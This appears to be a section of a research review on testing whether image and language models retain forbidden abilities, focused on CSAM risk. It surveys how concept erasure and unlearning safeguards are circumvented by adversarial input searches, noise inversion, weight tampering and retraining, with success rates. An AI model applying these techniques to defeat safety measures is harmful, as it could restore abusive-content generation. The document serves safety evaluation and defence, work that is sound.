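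Developers of new methods often test them by simply asking the model for the erased concept. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, tests the erasure of each object by requesting it 200 times and counting how many pictures a classifier still recognises. A low count shows that the request no longer works, but Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* why this is weak evidence that the concept is gone. A diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is random letters, so an erased model that produces a landscape for the prompt "church" may have lost only the connection between the word and what it learned about churches.

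### Searching for inputs with the weights fixed

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of at the time. They assumed an attacker who knows the erasure method and has a few example pictures of the concept, a fair amount of computing power and the model's weights, but may not change the weights. A program searched for an artificial "word" that would make the erased model draw the concept. The word is a list of numbers, so an ordinary user could not type it.

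With plain requests, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.9% of the pictures, averaged over ten objects and seven methods. After the search, it recognised the object in 57.9%, compared with 77.9% for the original model. For two film stars, the share rose from 8.2% to 67.1%. Fifty people rated how closely the pictures matched erased artistic styles, and the average rose from 1.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale.

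Using the artificial word can greatly reduce Q, the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of success. An ESD model given a plain prompt for a church produced one in 0.8% of attempts, which gives a Q of 373. With the artificial word, it succeeded in 87.4% of attempts and Q fell to 2, not counting the effort of the search.

Pham and colleagues also gave the artificial words to the original, unerased model, and it generated the concept too. They took this as a sign that the erasure methods had changed which inputs produce each concept without removing the concept itself.

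### From a church to a forbidden concept

Recovering erased churches from a model shows that the erasure method can fail. The result applies to a forbidden concept erased the same way only if the method works similarly on both, and results for individual objects give reason to doubt that. With one method, Forget-Me-Not, the search by Pham and colleagues recovered parachutes in 93.4% of attempts and churches in none, so a tester who tried only one of these objects would have approved or rejected the method depending on which one it was.

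The church result also didn't hold up. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried other searches on a model with churches erased by the same method, and the best search succeeded in 98% of cases. A failed recovery may therefore reflect a poor search or a particular copy of the erased model, while a successful one is strong evidence that the model can still produce the concept. Testers should try many concepts and several searches, and give most weight to the worst result.

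CSAM is also a combination of concepts, whereas these studies erased single objects, people and styles, or broad categories such as nudity. Lu and colleagues note that their 13 concepts include no actions, relationships or abstract ideas. A closer test would erase a harmless combination, such as a child in armour, while leaving children and armour in the model. Because the model would still have both parts to recombine, permanently erasing a combination may well be harder than erasing a single object such as a church.

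A developer might erase adult nudity and hope that CSAM disappears with it. Trying to recover adult nudity is legal in many places, and several researchers have done so. But if the model can also draw children, a search that rewards nudity might accidentally produce an illegal image. Trying to recover an erased concept such as churches avoids that risk, but it is a less relevant test.

### Whether newer methods hold

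Newer erasure methods are much better at resisting searches for words that bring back an erased concept. On ten objects and three art styles, Lu and colleagues found that such a search recovered 71.2% of what UCE had erased and 58.2% of what RECE had erased, but only 6.3% for STEREO. *TINA+* covers twelve erasure methods and includes stronger searches. Against STEREO, none of its five text-based searches recovered any of four objects in more than 10% of cases, and none ever recovered any of three celebrities.

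Xiang and colleagues then tried to recover erased concepts without a text prompt. Their method needs the model's weights and a picture of the erased concept. It works backwards from the picture to a pattern of starting noise, then checks whether the erased model, given an empty prompt, turns that noise back into a picture of the concept. The table shows the results for STEREO.

| Concept erased with STEREO | Best text-based search | Text-free search |
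|---|---|---|
| Church | 10% | 78% |
| Garbage truck | 6% | 66% |
| Parachute | 6% | 80% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 66% |
| Three celebrities | 0% | 46–94% |
| Adult nudity | 25% | 97% |

The researchers conclude that current methods often cut the link between text and image but leave the visual knowledge in place. The figures support this only if that knowledge came from the model, and it might have come from the picture. An artificial word in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, too few to describe a picture in detail. The starting noise has 16,384, as many as the finished latent, so it could hold most of the picture.

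Xiang and colleagues found that an unconstrained search can rebuild a concept even when the network has never learned it. Using a network with random weights, their search still produced recognisable portraits of a celebrity. An earlier version of their own method had the same flaw, so they added a constraint that penalises noise patterns far from those a real diffusion process would produce. In the three portraits they show, the random network then failed to produce a face that a detector could identify, while the erased models still rebuilt their concepts.

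The constraint makes the results more believable, but a random network is a weak control because it can't generate recognizable images of anything. A stronger test would use a well-trained model whose training data didn't include the celebrity. Because such a model is good at turning noise into faces, it might reconstruct even an unfamiliar face from suitable noise. If it did so as often as the erased models, the search would be measuring general image-generation ability.

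The text-free search also measures something very different from ordinary misuse, because it roughly reproduces the picture the tester supplies. Testing for CSAM this way would require the tester to start with an illegal picture and make another. The search is useful only for comparing erasure methods on harmless concepts.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two possible effects of erasure. In avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when the prompt names it, but could still draw it if guided to it in another way. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. Both look the same to someone who types a plain request, so the researchers proposed several further tests.

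- **Input search.** They looked for artificial words or unusual prompts that bring the concept back.
- **Visual context.** They gave the erased model part of a picture of the concept to fill in, or had the original model begin a picture and the erased model finish it.
- **Extra noise.** They added randomness during generation, so that the model might wander into the region it had learned to avoid.
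- **Substitutes.** They increased the strength of the erasure gradually and watched what the model drew in place of the concept.

They expected a model that avoids a concept to draw many different things in its place, because the prompt no longer steers it toward anything in particular. If the concept is destroyed, the prompt still steers the model to the same place, so it should settle on the nearest thing it can draw. The results mostly matched these expectations, with ESD producing varied replacements and gradient ascent tending to converge on one.

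The next table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last row shows how well each model still generated pictures of other things.

| Test | UCE | RECE | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Better of two input searches | 71.2% | 58.2% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Finishing a picture after 10 of 50 steps | 62.1% | 45.4% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
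| Extra noise | 21.9% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0% | 71.7% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

UCE seems to work by avoidance and gradient ascent by destruction. STEREO falls between them because it resisted the searches but brought back the concept in a fifth of the pictures begun by the original model. Another method, which subtracts the weight changes that come from learning the concept, held the search to a 6.2% success rate but still filled in recognisable pieces of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

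Some of these tests are less informative than they look. By the tenth step the original model has settled much of a picture's layout, so part of what the classifier recognises comes from the original. The filling-in test has a worse problem, because the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part that the researchers had supplied. All the erased models scored between 62% and 69% on it, against 78% for the original. In the test with extra noise, the researchers ran each model several times and kept the picture most similar to the concept, so the score isn't a success rate per attempt.

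The bottom row shows how destroying a concept damages the rest of the model. After gradient ascent or STEREO, models drew unrelated concepts recognisably only about half the time. This also makes the low scores in the rows above harder to interpret, because a model that has become bad at drawing in general will fail to draw churches too. A developer who wanted to sell the model would probably choose UCE and accept the risk that the erased concept could be recovered.

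### Measuring how hard the model resists

All these tests depend on the tester finding the right input. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, tries to measure the remaining ability without an adversarial prompt. The target quantity is

B = −log P,

where P is the probability that the erased model draws the concept when it runs normally. If P is 1%, B is 4.6, and if P is one in a million, B is 13.8.

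To estimate B, a program adds a small push at every denoising step and looks for the set of pushes that produces a picture of the concept with the least total effort. This effort is half the sum of the squared pushes, each multiplied by the length of its step. A theorem from probability theory shows that, for a random process with ideal pushes, the smallest average effort equals B. A weakly suppressed concept needs little effort, and a strongly suppressed one needs a lot. Two separate image-recognition systems must agree that the concept has appeared, so that the program can't succeed by fooling one of them with a meaningless pattern.

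Zhu compared these estimates with 1,500 ordinary pictures from each of 18 combinations of concept and erasure method, judged by different detectors. Higher barriers were associated with less leakage (rank correlation −0.76). In all 18 comparisons between two methods that had erased the same concept, the method with the higher barrier leaked less. Eleven of these comparisons involved SLD, which hardly suppressed the concepts when the prompt was explicit, so it was easy to predict which method would leak less. The other seven are stronger evidence, though there are few of them.

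The estimates can be used to rank methods but not to calculate probabilities. For adult nudity, the estimated barrier for ESD was 75.5. If that were the true value of B, nudity would practically never appear, but it appeared in 9.8% of the pictures. Zhu therefore claims only that the ranking is reliable. The leakage rates also varied greatly with the detector, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

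The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of detector. With SLD switched on, 85.5% of pictures from explicit requests contained nudity, almost as many as from the unprotected model. Only 14.1% of pictures from a standard set of indirect prompts did. A developer who tested only the standard set would have greatly overestimated how well SLD works.

RECE did best in this study, with a leakage rate of 1.4% for nudity, but that still gives a Q of only 213. That rate also applies to a user who isn't trying very hard. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, text-based searches defeated RECE's erasure of nudity in up to 66% of cases.

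The gentlest pushes can also help repair a model, because they show which traces of the concept remain. After Zhu used them to patch a UCE model, none of 1,500 pictures contained nudity, compared with 16.2% before. The true rate after the patch is probably below 0.2%, at least for similar requests. For CSAM, however, an ordinary tester can neither make this measurement nor create the patch, because the program has to steer the model into making the forbidden picture.

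### Bringing a concept back by retraining

Anyone with open weights can further train a model that has had a concept erased, and the less training it takes to restore the concept, the less protection erasure gave. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried this on ten objects and five artists' styles that ESD or UCE had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One method trained the model on example pictures of the concept. The other reversed the erasure signal, so the model learned to move toward the concept again.

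| Method | Original | After erasure | Retrained on pictures | Retrained by reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Each percentage is the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object. The researchers timed the process for one object, a cassette player, and it took four to six minutes on a single graphics card.

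Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure suppresses concepts without eliminating them. A few minutes of training brought the concepts back, which is strong evidence of a practical danger but weaker evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the model. The reversed training uses a target built from a model's noise estimates. The paper's formula appears to take these estimates from the original model, although Liu and Zhang refer elsewhere to signals within the erased one. If the estimates came from the original, the training copied the concept back from a model that still had it.

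The results for styles also suggest that the example pictures taught the model something new. When images were scored for similarity to a description of the style, the original model averaged 0.219 and the ESD models averaged 0.093. After retraining on pictures, the ESD models averaged 0.666, about three times the original's score. If retraining had only restored what was erased, the scores probably would not have risen so far above the original's.

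Retraining didn't always help, either. After erasure, the UCE model still drew golf balls in 68.5% of attempts, but training it on pictures of golf balls reduced that to 15%.

Studies differ even on how often an erased model draws the forbidden object when plainly asked for it. Liu and Zhang's UCE model still drew a church in 25% of attempts. Pham and colleagues had found 10% for the same method and object, and Zhu found 85.9%. All three teams judged objects with the same kind of classifier, so the gap probably comes from how they made the erased models or generated the pictures. A developer therefore can't rely on a published figure for a method and has to test the particular model.

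### Concepts that return on their own

Training a model on material unrelated to the erased concept gives better evidence that knowledge survives erasure. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to two versions of Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the models as a well-meaning developer might. In one task, they erased 100 celebrities and trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. They then used a face detector to measure how often a request for an erased celebrity produced the right face.

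| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

New learning is a poor explanation for the return of erased concepts. Training on pictures of other people might improve a model's portraits, but it can't teach the model what a particular actor looks like. The face must have remained in the weights, and ordinary training undid whatever kept the model from producing it. The argument is a little weaker for objects, because pictures of trucks might help a model draw cars.

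Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model. Erasure changes the weights in certain directions, and later training changes them in others. They prove that, in this model, later training partly reverses the erasure whenever the two sets of directions overlap. Even a small overlap can have a large effect in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training objective. The overlap would presumably be large if a model were trained on portraits after a portrait subject had been erased.

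The erased concept sometimes came back even when the prompt didn't ask for it. After the researchers erased cars and fine-tuned the model on other objects, a request for an aeroplane could produce a car. If the same thing happened with a forbidden concept, a hobbyist who fine-tuned the model on innocent pictures could get an illegal image from an innocent prompt.

UCE held up well in the celebrity task, but it is among the easiest methods to defeat with an input search, and it returned to 58% when Liu and Zhang retrained it on the erased objects. By Zhu's measure, ESD makes erased concepts harder to reach than UCE does, yet they came back almost completely after unrelated training. Lu and colleagues class ESD as avoidance. The effort needed to reach a concept while the weights are fixed is evidently a poor guide to how long the concept will stay erased once the weights change.

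### Recovery or new learning?

If a model whose concept of churches was erased can draw them after a few minutes of training on pictures of churches, it may have retained the concept or learned it again from the pictures. The success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so a tester needs to know how a model that never had the concept would respond to the same training.

Pham and colleagues ran an early control of this kind for their input search. They searched for artificial words for concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without any examples of a particular digit. In both cases the search worked much worse when the model had not learned the concept. Their recoveries of erased concepts are therefore fairly good evidence that the models retained the knowledge, at least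 where the success rate was high.

Creţu and colleagues ran the most useful control for retraining, although they were testing whether perfect filtering would keep a concept out of a model. They chose Sprigatito, a green cat-like Pokémon that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have seen because it first appeared after the model's training. They asked for it by name and with 20 different descriptions, five times each, and the model never produced it. They then trained the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito and asked for it wearing glasses.

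The creature's name contains the Spanish word for "small cat", which might have helped the model learn it, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled. When they trained only the denoising network, the model learned the creature and could put it in a forest, but it could not reliably add glasses. When they also trained the text encoder, the model drew the creature in glasses in 87 of 100 attempts under the original name and 85 of 100 under the scrambled one, according to one researcher's count.

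At 85%, Q is 2. A model that had never seen the creature could therefore learn it from a modest set of pictures and combine it with something it already knew. So the 47% and 58% that Liu and Zhang got by training on pictures don't show that the erased models remembered anything. The comparison is rough, since a classifier judged one set of pictures and a person the other, and a distinctive cartoon may be easier to learn than a chain saw. But anyone who treats successful retraining as a sign of retained knowledge now has the burden of proof.

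Recovering an erased concept shows that the model retained knowledge of it only if recovery takes less training than teaching the concept to a model that never had it. Suppose an erased model needs 20 pictures to draw churches half the time, and an otherwise identical model trained without churches needs 200. The erased model needs 90% fewer pictures, and that reduction measures how much it retained. If both need 200, the erasure worked as well as never training the model on churches.

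Such a comparison requires two models that differ only in whether their training data included the concept, and training them is expensive. Creţu and colleagues have already trained some pairs that come close, using full and filtered versions of the same image collections. Someone could erase "child" from the model trained on the full collection, retrain both models on the same ordinary pictures of children, and see which one learned faster. The filter missed some pictures of children, so the filtered model would have a small head start, and the test would somewhat understate what the erased model had kept.

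### When fine-tuning fails to teach

Okawa and colleagues found contrary evidence when they deliberately gave a small model a confusing set of training pictures. The pictures showed large red circles, large red triangles, small blue circles and small blue triangles. One element of the code describing each picture was switched on only for the small blue triangles. The model wrongly linked that element to triangles, and drew small triangles where it should have drawn circles. The researchers then added examples of missing combinations and trained it further. In some cases it kept drawing triangles, and in others the new examples overwrote what it had already learned.

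If fine-tuning often failed to add abilities to large models too, a successful recovery would be good evidence that the ability was already there. But the small model had learned only a few shapes and had to unlearn a wrong association before it could learn the right one. Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast range of pictures, including cats, cartoons and people in glasses, and only had to recombine what it had already learned.

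The trouble with the scrambled name resembles their result a little. There too, the model had learned the new thing but couldn't combine it freely until the researchers also trained the part that reads the prompt. How easily a model learns something new evidently depends on the model, the concept and the parts training can change, so a control with one cartoon creature can't serve as the baseline for every recovery test.

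### When the difference matters for safety

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and gets a forbidden image from it ten minutes later does the same harm whether the model had retained the concept or learned it again. In the security game, both routes have a short adaptation time and a small Q. Creţu and colleagues set the goal that a defence should make recovery take as much effort as training a model from scratch, and both routes take far less.

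This limits what erasure can achieve with open weights. Even a perfectly erased model would be like one that had never seen the concept, and such a model could still learn it from 200 pictures.

The difference matters more for a closed model, because its users can usually only search for inputs, and destroying the knowledge would leave them nothing to find. But destroying it would also do some damage to the model's other abilities. Most of the searches described above used access to the weights, so they probably overstate what a customer could do through a website.

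Teaching a model a new concept takes example pictures, although an offender may have some or may use lawful pictures of the separate components. But a concept that the model has kept despite erasure can return after training on something harmless, without any examples of the concept. Before releasing an erased model, a developer should therefore fine-tune it on several kinds of ordinary pictures and check whether harmless concepts erased by the same method come back.

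## How well the proxies predict what models produce

A proxy is useful only if models that score high on it produce the forbidden output more often than models that score low. To check this, researchers need a set of models for which they know both the proxy score and the true success rate, measured at a stated level of access and effort. The set should include models that almost never produce the output, so that researchers can count false alarms, and models from developers whose models were not used to build the proxy.

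### What a validation study would report

Rank agreement shows whether the proxy puts the models in the right order. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A platform that has time to investigate only its 50 most suspicious files needs little more than a proxy that ranks them correctly.

Calibration measures how closely a proxy's estimates match the true success rates. Suppose a proxy estimates rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% for three models whose true rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. It ranks the models correctly, but a developer relying on it would think a user needs 2,995 queries for a 95% chance of getting a forbidden image from the first model, when 29 are enough.

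A study should also count misses and false alarms at the threshold a platform would use. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a detector with an excellent AUROC may still miss too many models at that threshold.

Almost nobody can lawfully measure how often a model produces CSAM, because that means generating the images. In the strongest evidence so far, Suriyakumar and colleagues detected all 126 CSAM adapters, but they compared their scores with what each adapter was trained on. They did not measure how often the adapters produce abusive images, so nobody can say whether a higher score means a more dangerous adapter. Researchers have to look instead at abilities they can lawfully observe.

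### Language models whose hidden abilities testers can bring out

The largest study of this sort concerns biology. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, started with a language model that correctly answered 70% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They applied eight methods of unlearning, the text-model equivalent of concept erasure, and saved copies at several stages, which gave them 65 models including one ready-made model. The best-known methods cut the score to about 25%, which is what guessing would achieve.

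They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the input, as a customer could, and the other six were tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or activations. The researchers wanted to know whether a tester could use the tampering attacks to predict the damage from an input attack that nobody had thought of yet.

Further training on biology papers gave a cautious estimate of how much knowledge input attacks could recover. The better of two further-training attacks recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder check, the UK AI Security Institute supplied an input attack that only the authors affiliated with it knew. Further training recovered at least as much as this attack on 60 models, so the estimate was too low for the other five.

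The figure of 65 overstates the evidence because the models are far from independent. All of them descend from one original, and most are successive copies from the same eight training runs. For this reason, the researchers do not treat their p-values as formal tests. The results of the five input attacks were also closely correlated (0.78 to 0.97), and a new kind of attack might be less similar.

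A cautious estimate can also be too cautious to be useful. The next table shows the share of questions that some of the models answered correctly. For each method, it uses the copy with the best balance of forgetting and general ability.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
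| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Input attacks recovered almost none of the suppressed capability from the model treated with Representation Rerouting, while tampering recovered nearly all of it. The last column measures the danger of an open-weight model directly, since any user can tamper with the weights, but it overstates what customers could get from a closed model. TAR resisted tampering best, but the model could barely write fluent text afterwards.

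The tampering results also don't rank the methods by how well they resist input attacks. RMU did worse than Representation Rerouting against input attacks but better against tampering. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between the two sets of published scores is about −0.15. Eight models are too few to show that the true relationship is negative, but there is no sign that the tampering scores usefully predict the ranking on input attacks.

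Gentler kinds of tampering were better for ranking models. Removing the least important weights, or training the model briefly on unrelated text, recovered less knowledge, but the amount recovered across the 65 models correlated with the success of input attacks and, less strongly, with that of the Institute's attack. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst input attack from the results of four other attacks. Their predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.77 when all four were input attacks and at 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. A tester might therefore use mild tampering to compare models and further training to estimate the worst case.

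The Institute also had its own test of dangerous biological ability, with different questions. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.64. Once the researchers allowed for this overlap, most of the tampering results on the first test did little to predict performance on the second. This result is less encouraging, and it matters most for forbidden outputs. The researchers conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks without being informative about new tasks.

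Testers can't train an image model toward CSAM, because that would create an abuse-image generator. They can run tampering tests only on harmless concepts, such as parachutes, and have to assume that the results carry over to CSAM. If results carry over poorly between two biology tests, they may carry over even more poorly from parachutes to abusive images.

### From an adapter's weights to what it does

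Several researchers claim to recognise a harmful adapter from its weights alone. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, also compared the weights with behaviour, using 38 adapters for one small language model. Ten came from ordinary training, eight from training the model to prefer the more harmful of two answers, and six from training it to prefer the less helpful one. Another ten came from steering, which calculates the weight changes directly without any training. The remaining four were left over from an earlier trial.

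The method breaks each table of weight changes, ΔW, into a sum of simple patterns,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each σ is the strength of a pattern, and the lists u and v give its direction in the layer's output and input. From these, Paul calculated the overall size of the change, how far a few patterns dominated it, and how closely its directions matched those of an average harmless adapter. A linear classifier turned the measurements into a probability that the adapter was abnormal.

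To measure behaviour, Paul gave the adapted models 330 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. The models trained toward harmful answers complied with 26.6% of the requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary ones. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's probability and the compliance rate was 0.72, above the 0.60 target Paul had set in advance.

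That is only limited evidence that weights predict behaviour, because the classifier mostly sorted the adapters into two groups. It scored nearly all the ordinary ones close to 0.001 and the abnormal ones close to 0.999. With 10 ordinary and 14 abnormal adapters, a score that only separated the two groups, with no information about severity, could reach a rank correlation of 0.85. The classifier had probably also been trained on most of these 24 adapters, since its test group held only 11.

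The classifier raised false alarms on the six adapters trained toward unhelpful answers. It flagged them with as much confidence as the harmful adapters, but they complied with only 15.3% of the harmful requests, little more than normal. It had detected unusual training, which in these six mostly made the answers unhelpful rather than harmful.

The classifier did worst on the adapters made by steering. When Paul trained it without any of these, it rated every one of them safer than every adapter trained toward bad answers. Its AUROC was 0.00, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. A platform that relied on it would have approved every adapter made by this unfamiliar method. However, the steered models could produce only repetitive nonsense, so the classifier had not missed a working harmful adapter. Nobody knows how it would rate a working harmful adapter made by an unfamiliar method.

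The nonsense also distorted the measurement of behaviour. The automatic judge called 99.4% of it unsafe, while a stronger model found nothing harmful in 300 answers. If Paul had kept those six steered adapters in the analysis, the judge's mistakes would have raised the rank correlation from 0.72 to 0.84, making the proxy look better than it was.

For images, the closest test of calibration used the ages of people in harmless training pictures. Africa and colleagues trained a detector on adapters that had each been trained on pictures of only children, only youths or only adults. They then tested it on 270 new adapters whose training pictures were between 10% and 90% children and the rest adults. Although the detector had not been trained on mixtures, its probability of "child" rose with the true share of children, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

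The detector's probability exceeded 50% only when about 55% of the pictures showed children. That is reasonable for a detector designed to identify the larger group, but a platform looking for abusive material also needs to detect small shares. An adapter trained on 20% forbidden images and 80% ordinary ones might get a low score. In another test, the researchers tried to detect adapters trained on a small share of face pictures among unrelated ones. Detection was moderately good when faces made up 5–10% of the pictures, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88.

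Another test used no labelled examples and flagged any adapter that looked unusual. It picked out textures and landscapes easily but did no better than chance on age, at 0.49. A platform therefore can't expect abusive adapters to stand out by themselves. All these tests compare an adapter's weights with its training pictures, so they don't measure how often the adapter produces images of children when someone uses it.

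### Does robustness on one concept predict robustness on another?

If erasure test results carried over between concepts, a developer could test a dozen harmless concepts and make a reasonable guess about a forbidden one. Published results suggest that the ranking of erasure methods may carry over better than the rates.

When Xiang and colleagues attacked STEREO, their text-based and text-free searches both recovered adult nudity more often than any object or celebrity. A developer who had tested only objects and celebrities would have greatly overestimated how well STEREO erased nudity.

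Nudity may be easier to recover because it is a broad category. An erasure method has to deal with the many words and pictures that relate to it, whereas a single species of fish has few names and always looks much the same. CSAM is also a broad category, so tests on single objects probably overstate how well erasure would work on it.

RECE was weaker than STEREO both when Lu and colleagues tested objects and art styles and when Xiang and colleagues tested nudity. But the gap was ninefold in the first tests and less than threefold in the second, and the two teams used different searches, so this one rough comparison is only weak evidence that the order of methods holds across types of content.

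A proper test would apply a dozen erasure methods to objects, styles, people and adult nudity, and attack every resulting model with the same searches. Researchers would then predict the results for nudity from those for the other three kinds of concept and measure the error. Nudity is the most useful kind to hold back because adults in many countries can lawfully study it, provided that the models can't draw children, and nothing else they can lawfully study is closer to the forbidden case.

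### Sexualised images of minors that nobody requested

One study, *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models* (Göller and Steinebach, 2026), examined real outputs to measure how often image generators depict minors when the user has asked for adults. According to ATHENE (2026), the German cybersecurity research centre behind the work, the researchers generated 400,000 erotic images with six widely used models, and every prompt explicitly requested adults. All six models produced images of people whom software classified as minors, and the highest share was 36%.

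At a rate of 36%, a user who asked for seven pictures of adults would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one that the software considers illegal. ATHENE warns that possessing such an image can be a crime in Germany even if the user never meant to make it. In its announcement, ATHENE does not state the legal basis on which the researchers made their images.

The weak point is the age-estimation software, which often misestimates age from a face or body. *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* indicates the scale of these errors.

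 That paper, from 2025, started from an average error of about 4.2 years on its test photographs and set out to reduce it.

If the estimator in the German study was about as accurate and its errors followed a bell curve, it would classify about 22% of people who look 22 and about 1% of people who look 30 as minors. A model that drew only 22-year-olds could then seem to produce minors in more than a fifth of its images. The estimator would also classify about 35% of people who look 16 as adults. The true rate could therefore be well below or above the reported one. Having people check a random sample would have narrowed the range, but they would have had to look at sexualised images of apparent children.

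Comparisons between the models are more reliable than the rates themselves, as long as the software makes similar mistakes on each model's output. Its mistakes may differ if one model tends to draw young adults and another draws older ones.

The study offers some support for the component rule. All six models could evidently draw erotic images, and presumably children too, so the rule would have flagged them all, and all six produced images that the software classified as depicting minors. But no model failed the component tests, so the study can't show how often the rule gives a false alarm. Göller and Steinebach also measured what happens when users ask for adults. They did not set out to measure the rate for someone deliberately seeking CSAM, which could be much higher.

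### How authorised testers could check a proxy

If Britain authorises testers under its new defence, they could measure how often models produce the forbidden content and publish only how those rates compare with the proxies. Two studies have used parts of this arrangement. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their method on CSAM adapters that remained with authorised bodies. In the study of unlearning, most of the authors saw how well the UK AI Security Institute's attack worked without learning what it was. A full check could have five steps.

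1. The researchers who developed the proxy fix their code and thresholds and hand them over.
2. The authorised body chooses models from the whole range of proxy scores and records the scores before generating anything.
3. Its staff prompt each model on an isolated computer, with access and effort agreed beforehand.
4. Software makes a first judgement of each image, trained staff settle the doubtful cases, and the body then destroys the images.
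5. The body publishes the rank correlation, the calibration, and the numbers of misses and false alarms, without naming any model.

The second step needs to include models that the proxy scored low. If the staff tested only flagged models, they would learn how many flags were false but nothing about what the proxy had missed.

They could also create fewer illegal images by stopping at the first one from each model. Generating 100 images from each of 40 models with an average success rate of 10% would create about 400 illegal images. Stopping at the first success, or after 299 failures, would create at most 40. The number of attempts gives only a rough estimate of each model's success rate, but that is often enough to rank the models. If one model succeeds 10% of the time and another 1%, the chance that the first takes more attempts than the second is less than one in ten.

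Testing 40 models would still leave wide margins of error. If 20 of them produced CSAM and the proxy flagged all 20, the testers could be 95% confident only that it detects at least 86% of such models. They should leave out any model tuned to depict a real child, since even one image would harm that child again. This omission would make the check less complete, because such models are among those platforms most need to find.

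Nobody has been able to test whether the rate at which a model produces a harmless stand-in predicts the rate at which it produces forbidden content. The same staff could test this by measuring how readily each model draws a child wearing glasses, or some better stand-in, and comparing the two rates.

### The best evidence for each proxy

The direction of error in this table is a judgement based on the available studies, because nobody has published a comparison of these proxies with true rates for CSAM.

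| Proxy | Quantity it measures | Best validation so far | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component concepts | Whether a model can draw each ingredient separately | Small models trained on shapes and faces; six image generators that all produced apparent minors | Too high for models that combine concepts badly; too low if users can add a missing ingredient |
| Stand-in concept | Success rate for a harmless combination | Human ratings of children wearing glasses; no comparison with CSAM | Unknown, and may differ between small and commercial models |
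| Internal activations | Whether somebody trained an adapter on the forbidden category | Detection of all 126 CSAM adapters, with no measurement of their outputs | Too many flags where abusive files are rare; too low for merged files and base models |
| Adapter weights | The main subject or aim of an adapter's training | Rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of children in harmless training pictures; 0.72 with harmful behaviour in 24 text adapters | Too high for training that is unusual but harmless; too low for unfamiliar methods and small shares of forbidden images |
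| Scoring without sampling | Probability of an exact text, or of a rare output | Agreement with repeated sampling for 250 passages; 72% of rare-output forecasts within a factor of ten | Too low when many wordings would do equal harm; forecasts err both ways |
| Recovery attacks | How easily a suppressed ability returns | Further training matched or beat the best of five input attacks on 64 of 65 text models | Too high for customers of a closed model; too low if the search is weak or the harmless concept is easier to erase |
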